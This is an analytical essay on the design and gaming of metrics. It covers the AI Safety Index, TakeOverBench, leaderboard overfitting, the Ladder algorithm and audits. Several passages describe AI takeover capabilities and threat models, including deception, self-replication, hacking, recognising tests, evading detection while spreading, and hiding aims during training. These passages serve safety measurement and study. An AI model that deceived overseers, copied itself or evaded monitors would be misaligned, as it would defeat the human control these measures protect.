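The Doomsday Clock's vagueness protects it from some kinds of gaming. A government can't find an easy way to move it back four seconds, because no rule defines what would do so. The board that sets the Clock has more room to game it. The Bulletin describes itself as a media organisation at heart, and a record setting makes better news than an unchanged one, so readers have to trust that the board ignores this. The Clock doesn't need much precision as an alarm meant to start conversations, but it would be nearly useless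 as a running score for people working on risk, because they could never see whether their own work had moved it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades.

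eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover governance and openness as well as technical tests, so they don't certify that any particular model is safe to use.

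Only one of the six domains, existential safety, covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of extremely powerful AI. No company got higher than a C− in it. If the six domains counted equally, a company with an F in existential safety and a B in everything else would average 2.5 and finish ahead of OpenAI. For someone whose main concern is extinction, the existential safety grades are much more useful than the overall ranking.

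Grades are also difficult to compare across editions because the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for existential safety in the winter 2025 edition. A later C− could reflect a better plan or a more lenient panel. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions.

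The Future of Life Institute tells companies how they can improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice would restrict what a company can do, such as its recommendation that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers. Other advice is mainly to produce documents, such as a published safety framework or a whistleblower policy, which a company could do without changing how it builds AI. The reviewers seem aware of this, and complain that existing frameworks "have weak teeth" and that public statements are a poor guide to what companies do. A panel that can mark down an empty document is harder to game than a checklist, but less consistent.

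Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and this may partly explain some of the low grades. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let anyone download and modify their models. The objection has some force, since a company can't monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. But a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw may be more dangerous, in which case the company deserves a lower grade.

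### TakeOverBench

In January 2026 two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks what AI systems can do. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, described it as a benchmark for AI takeover. The developers began with nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 research paper, including deception, hacking and a system's ability to copy itself to other computers. They chose an existing test for each capability where they could find one, and linked the capabilities to four scenarios in which people lose control. These are some of the entries on the site's *Benchmarks* page in April 2026.

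| Capability | Test | Best score | Months since an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it is an AI and when people are testing it | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Copying itself | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Hacking | Cybench | 55% | 6 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |

Many of these tests are loose proxies. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts events, which is only a small part of gaining political power. The scores can also be badly out of date. The site's best result for self-copying came from a model that had been out for more than a year, and newer models could be much better at it without the chart changing.

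One reader asked whether a test reaching 100% would mean AI takes over. Otto replied that it would not, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before a takeover becomes possible. In most cases, the percentage is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The site extends each trend into the future with a fitted curve, which is S-shaped and levels off if the test has a maximum score. When the curve nears the top, the test may stop being informative, but a worried reader could easily mistake that date for the date of a takeover.

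The time-horizon score shows how much a score can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. At first, 100% meant that a model succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, objected that eight hours was too little for a takeover and suggested 40, which he later described as more of an initial guess at a warning level. The developers changed the scale within a week and, to their credit, did so publicly. But a model that could handle 4.8-hour tasks would have gone from 60% to 12% with no change in what it could do, and anyone following the score would have seen the danger apparently fall by four-fifths.

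Another reader raised the problem of Goodhart's law and gave a 73% chance that careless developers would "benchmaxx" the site by training their models to score well on its tests. The site would then help produce the dangerous skills it was meant to warn people about.

A developer of the site replied that AI companies have little commercial reason to make a model better at something like biological weapons, and that they already compete on the commercially valuable tests, such as METR's. The developer added that the site only republishes scores from existing tests, so a company that wanted to chase them could do so without it. These replies are fairly convincing. Ranking high on a chart of takeover risk is also poor advertising, unlike ranking high on a chart of programming ability.

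The opposite reaction may be more likely. A company that dislikes appearing on the chart can simply publish less, and the number would then understate the danger. Most of the top scores on the site belonged to Anthropic's Claude models, and one of the people who collected the data thought this was partly because Anthropic publishes more results than its rivals.

TakeOverBench admits that it lacks a tested account of how a takeover would happen, without which nobody can say which scores matter. EleutherAI, a research group, has proposed building one. It notes that people in AI safety put the chance of takeover anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. Its model pits AI systems that help people find subversive behaviour against others that try to avoid detection and spread. Instead of arguing about one overall probability, the group wants to track the quantities that decide the contest, such as how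 often the first kind of system catches the second. These could be more useful to measure if the model resembles the real contest.

### Effects on decisions

Some companies seem to have responded to the AI Safety Index. When the winter 2025 edition came out, Cumming (2025) reported in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. In the next edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law may explain the new documents better than the index does.

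The companies moved the other way on a more demanding commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index. A ranking can only weakly discourage a retreat that all the leading companies make together, because none of them loses its place.

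There is less evidence that governments have responded. A researcher preparing a report on existential risk for the Estonian parliament's think-tank said he had found several sources through the 2020 database, which is useful but far from a change in policy. A year after its previous Clock warning, the Bulletin complained that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive "rather than heed this warning". Those governments might have behaved even worse without the Clock, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out, since nobody can observe a world without it.

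Open Philanthropy rewarded the persuasion tournament's organisers afterwards, but it is unclear whether the results redirected any of its grants. The most direct report of a number changing what someone did comes from MichaelA, who believes the 2008 survey influenced his career. This report relies on one person's memory of his own motives, and he later questioned the reliability of the survey, which was small.

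## Safeguards and when to use them

An organiser who expects people to game a score can change what she measures, check the results, or make the reward depend less on the score.

In 2023 Manheim expanded his article on metrics into a catalogue of safeguards. He supports most of them with examples rather than experiments. The table also includes audits and the Ladder algorithm, which have more evidence behind them.

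| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures | People neglect whatever the score leaves out | The organiser has to find the loopholes in each measure |
| Secret or changing measures | People learn the shortcuts | Honest entrants also have to guess what counts |
| A threshold | People push a score past the range in which it tracked the goal | Nobody has a reason to go beyond it |
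| Expert judgement | Freak errors, and entries that fit the rules but are useless | Experts' time, and the risk of favouritism |
| Payment after checking | Gains that don't last | Entrants wait for their money |
| Audits | False figures | Fees, and the risk of punishing honest people |
| The Ladder algorithm | Contestants fit their entries to the leaderboard | Small improvements get no feedback |
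| A retirement date | A score wears out with use | Old and new results are hard to compare |

### Changing what counts

If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as the hours spent on it, gives the school a reason not to abolish that subject. But extra measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when a teacher who alters reading answers can also alter science answers.

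How the organiser combines the measures also matters. Suppose a project scores 6 out of 10 each for accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and the entrant can fake a 10 for clarity. His average rises to 7.3, but if the lowest mark decides the result, he gains nothing. The drawback is that one unfair mark of 2 would then reduce the project's result to 2, whereas its average would fall only to 4.7.

Keeping the measure secret can stop people from concentrating on it. Suppose the employer in the two-task model can measure both tasks after all. She tells the worker, who has ten hours to divide, that she will toss a coin at the end of the week to decide which task earns a dollar an hour. If he spends all ten hours on one task, he gets $10 or nothing. If he spends five on each, he gets $5 either way. A worker who dislikes risk will divide his time evenly, which is what the job needs.

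*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses the harder case in which the worker finds one task easier and the employer doesn't know which. It identifies conditions under which an uncertain reward works better than a transparent one. The uncertainty still exposes the worker to more risk, so he may want higher pay.

Secret measures are also hard to keep secret. Manheim expects people to infer them from who gets rewarded, so he thinks they work best if the organiser uses them once and then changes them, as examiners do with questions. They are therefore poorly suited to a running score, because every update gives people another clue. For a contest, a sponsor could publish ten possible checks in advance and draw three by lot after the deadline. Entrants would know what kind of work she wants, and she couldn't pick the checks that favour a friend.

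A threshold limits how hard people push. On the step-count leaderboard described earlier, walking 45,000 steps a day did people no more good than walking 5,000. A badge for reaching 10,000 would give nobody a reason to walk 45,000. But people may game results near the threshold, as with the ambulance times recorded just under eight minutes. A limit can also become a target. Manheim describes airlines that had to log their crews' duty hours and then tried to keep everyone close to the legal maximum, which may have left crews more tired than before.

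Expert judgement is most useful at the top of a ranking, where the worst scoring errors end up. In the example with 10,000 entries and a one-in-1,000 chance of a huge scoring mistake, about ten entries have one, and the winner is nearly always among them. An expert who read the top 20 would probably reject the mis-scored ones and find an excellent entry just below them, without having to read the other 9,980. But experts can be biased. Manheim notes that when programmers rate each other, sloppy work gets less credit, but people may flatter their colleagues, or rate them unfairly low if they are competing for the same bonus.

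### The Ladder algorithm

Every leaderboard score reveals a little information about the correct answers. Kaggle's hidden final score protects the prize, but it doesn't keep the public board accurate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the problem. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. Each set kept is right slightly more often than wrong on the cases used for the public score, so combining them by vote raises that score.

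Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried a version of this on a leaderboard with 1,000 cases. The score rose from 50% to 80% within about 1,000 submissions, but the final entry would have done no better than chance on new cases.

The Ladder algorithm stops this by publishing less. The organiser sets a margin, here one percentage point. If a submission beats the team's published best by more than the margin, the board shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise the board doesn't change, and the team doesn't learn the submission's score.

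| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 72% |

The attacker now learns very little from random guessing. Of 1,000 random submissions, only about seven would set a new record even if no margin were required, so he sees about seven new scores instead of 1,000.

Blum and Hardt prove a guarantee for a board with *n* cases and *k* submissions. With high probability, the published score always stays within a fixed multiple of

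*(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)*

of the true score of the team's best submission so far, meaning what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. This holds however cleverly the team uses earlier results to design its next submission. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to *√(k/n)*. With a million cases, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make that error ten times larger, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 8%.

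The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. Zheng shows that the bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a contestant holds, so eight accounts double it. For someone who opens a new account for every submission, the board works like an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Zheng roughly calculates that a board needs about 1,000 cases to be accurate to within ten percentage points and a million to be within one.

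With little data, the Ladder can fail badly. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contest with 120 cases and 1,000 possible predictors, none of them related to the answer. Their attack tried every predictor, kept the last one that changed the published score, and then looked for another to add to it. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the published error had fallen to about 0.4, when an accurate figure would have been close to 1. They propose publishing an average over random resamples of the cases, which obscures the information the attack depends on. A cap on submissions would also stop the attack, but would give honest teams fewer chances to improve.

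Most contests may not need the Ladder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of serious overfitting. Among the best entries, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly contests with unusual or very small test sets, including one with 90 public cases. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed.

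The Ladder therefore protects against determined attackers, but it also delays feedback. A team that improves by a tenth of a point at a time would get no feedback until it had made about ten improvements. Feedback seems to be what kept students submitting in the Illinois trial, so withholding it could lower effort.

### Retiring a score

Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if the organiser keeps announcing results from it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and ARC Prize acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The Kaggle results suggest that the damage from reuse is often small, but those contests closed after a few months and most had far more than 100 cases.

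Manheim advises organisers to set a date for reviewing a metric when they introduce it, and to list events that would bring the review forward. A sponsor might hold the review early if entries score much worse on fresh cases than on the old ones, or if the leaders are close to the maximum score. Setting the date in advance helps because people who do well on a metric will want to keep it, and an organiser who has publicised it may too.

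When an organiser replaces a test, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. The organiser can partly fix this by running both tests on the same entries for one round. If the same ten AI models average 80% on the old test and 65% on the new one, readers will know that the 15-point drop came from the change of test.

### Audits and penalties

The Ladder can't help when the figures themselves are false. For that, somebody has to check them, and people have to expect a loss if they are caught. Suppose gaming a score gains an entrant $10,000, and audits catch 10% of those who do it. Someone who is caught forfeits the gain and suffers a further loss of *L*. On average, gaming brings him:

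*0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × L*

This is negative only if the further loss *L* is more than $90,000. In general, for a gain of *G* and a probability *p* of being caught, *L* has to exceed *G(1 − p)/p*.

| Chance of being caught | Further loss needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $2,500 |

A large company could pay $90,000, but a volunteer usually can't, and threatening to take more than someone has deters them no more than threatening to take everything. Audits must catch at least 25% of cases if a small charity has at most $30,000 to lose, and at least 83% if a volunteer can lose only a reputation worth $2,000 to him.

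Heavy penalties also deter honest entrants. If auditors wrongly penalise one honest entrant in 100, a $90,000 penalty costs honest entrants an average of $900 each, about two-thirds of what the average ELK entry earned. Many volunteers and small organisations would sensibly stay away.

It is usually better to make detection more likely. Suppose a $10,000 prize attracts 50 entries and a thorough audit costs $1,000. Auditing a random tenth of the entries costs $5,000 and will probably miss the winner. Auditing only the winner costs $1,000. If that catches 80% of cheats, a loss of $2,500 on top of the prize is enough to deter cheating, and exclusion from later rounds might amount to that. Auditing only the top scorer doesn't work for hospital ratings or forum karma, where every score matters.

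The sponsor should also check before she pays, because she may never recover money that a cheat has already spent. Even a short delay can help. In Chicago, a retest a few weeks after the exam exposed many of the false gains. But a long delay is expensive for entrants. To a team that borrows at 20% a year, $10,000 paid in two years is worth about $6,900 today. The sponsor could pay half at once and the rest after the check.

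The calculation assumes that people care only about money and know the odds. Real audits can work without enormous fines, although they don't catch everything. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, the chance of a government audit rose from about 4% to 100%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate their actual cost.

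Guaranteeing an audit of every project reduced the share of spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could be humiliating. They mostly found faults in procedure rather than proof of theft, which may explain why so much money still went missing. Officials who faced these audits also gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Auditing every project therefore doesn't guarantee that cheats are caught, and people may switch to something the auditors don't check.

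Audits can also weaken informal checks. In some of the same villages, Olken encouraged residents to attend meetings where officials explained their spending, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the data in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that the encouragement had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. If this result holds elsewhere, bringing in official auditors could reduce the checking that community members already do of each other's work.

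Auditors have their own incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

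The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had another agency repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The trial tested these changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. But it gives the organiser of an AI inspection scheme good reason not to let a company choose and pay its own auditor.

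### The case against safeguards

Every safeguard adds expense, secrecy or room for personal judgment. Auditors and expert judges charge for their time. Secret criteria are hard for outsiders to check, and a judge who can overrule a score can use that power to favour a friend. The astronomers on the Board of Longitude had this kind of discretion when they judged John Harrison's clocks, even though they favoured a rival method.

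Secrecy also makes a score less effective at steering effort, which is why the organiser published it. Suppose a sponsor wants a cheaper air filter and an entrant has 100 hours to work on one. If he knows what she wants, he spends all 100 hours on reducing the cost. If she hides her criteria, and he thinks cost, noise, size, weight and appearance are equally likely to count, he may spend only 20. Hiding the criteria makes the cost measure harder to game, but she loses four-fifths of the effort she wanted on reducing cost. She would do better to announce that cost matters and keep secret only how she will test it. Manheim likewise limits secrecy to cases where people already understand the goal.

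Safeguards also interfere with each other. A panel of experts can assess parts of the work that a formula misses, but the panel's marks are harder to audit than a formula's. Changing the test every year stops people from learning its weaknesses, but it also makes a ten-year trend impossible to see.

These objections are strongest when the reward is small. A forum that gives away $500 for the best post shouldn't spend $5,000 protecting it. The objections are weaker for a $10 million prize, which will attract people willing to spend a lot on gaming it. For prizes between these sizes, Manheim suggests comparing the value of the better incentives with the harm from the perverse ones. If the harm is greater, the organiser should stop rewarding the number.

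A manager who decides not to tie bonuses to a measure may still be able to use it to see who is struggling and who could help them. But measures intended for diagnosis are sometimes later used for evaluation. Manheim describes a British reading test for six-year-olds that was designed to find children who needed help but soon became a way to grade their teachers.

### Choosing between a prize, a score, a grant and no metric

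An organiser can take the main decisions in this order:

1. State the goal and get the people in charge to agree on it. If they can't agree, don't publish a score.
2. Ask whether an outsider could confirm success within a few years, for much less than the reward. If not, rule out a prize for reaching a target and any score that carries money.
3. If success can be confirmed, ask who could do the work. If the funder knows, and they need money to start, give them a grant or contract. If she doesn't know, offer a prize.
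4. Add a running score only if many people will make repeated attempts at the same task and the easiest way to score well is to do the work.
5. Before launch, ask a few people to find ways of gaming the measure. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming". Add safeguards against what they find, or drop the reward if the safeguards would cost more than it is worth.
6. Set a date for reviewing or retiring the measure.

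Suppose a funder wants a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can agree on what it should do, and a laboratory can test it within months. The funder doesn't know whether the best design will come from a chip company, a university or someone she has never heard of, so a prize makes sense. She probably shouldn't add a public leaderboard, because only a few teams will enter, each will build only a few prototypes, and she can give them their results privately.

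Pre-gaming might reveal that a team could pass the test by slowing down all computing until training became impractical. The funder can prevent this by also requiring that existing models run at nearly full speed. She should set a maximum price for the device instead of ranking entries by price, since ranking might lead teams to save money on security. She can publish what the device must withstand but keep the exact attacks secret. She might pay $200,000 for a working prototype so that small teams can afford to continue. She might also hold back half of the main prize until hired attackers have spent six months trying to defeat the winning device.

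Suppose a funder wants to know whether a future AI system could hide its aims throughout training. People can agree that the question matters, but no test available today could confirm a theory about systems that don't exist yet, so she can't offer a prize for reaching a target. Paying for published papers or forum votes would reward researchers for publishing or being popular, whether or not they were right.

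She should instead give two-year grants to researchers whom experts consider capable, and pay critics to look for mistakes in their work. If she doesn't know enough capable people, she could run a small contest to find some, as ARC did with ELK, and then offer them grants. She doesn't need a public score. A private count of finished drafts might help her notice that a project has stalled, but she should read the drafts and talk to the researchers before deciding anything. If they learn that renewal depends on the count, they will have a reason to split one good paper into three.
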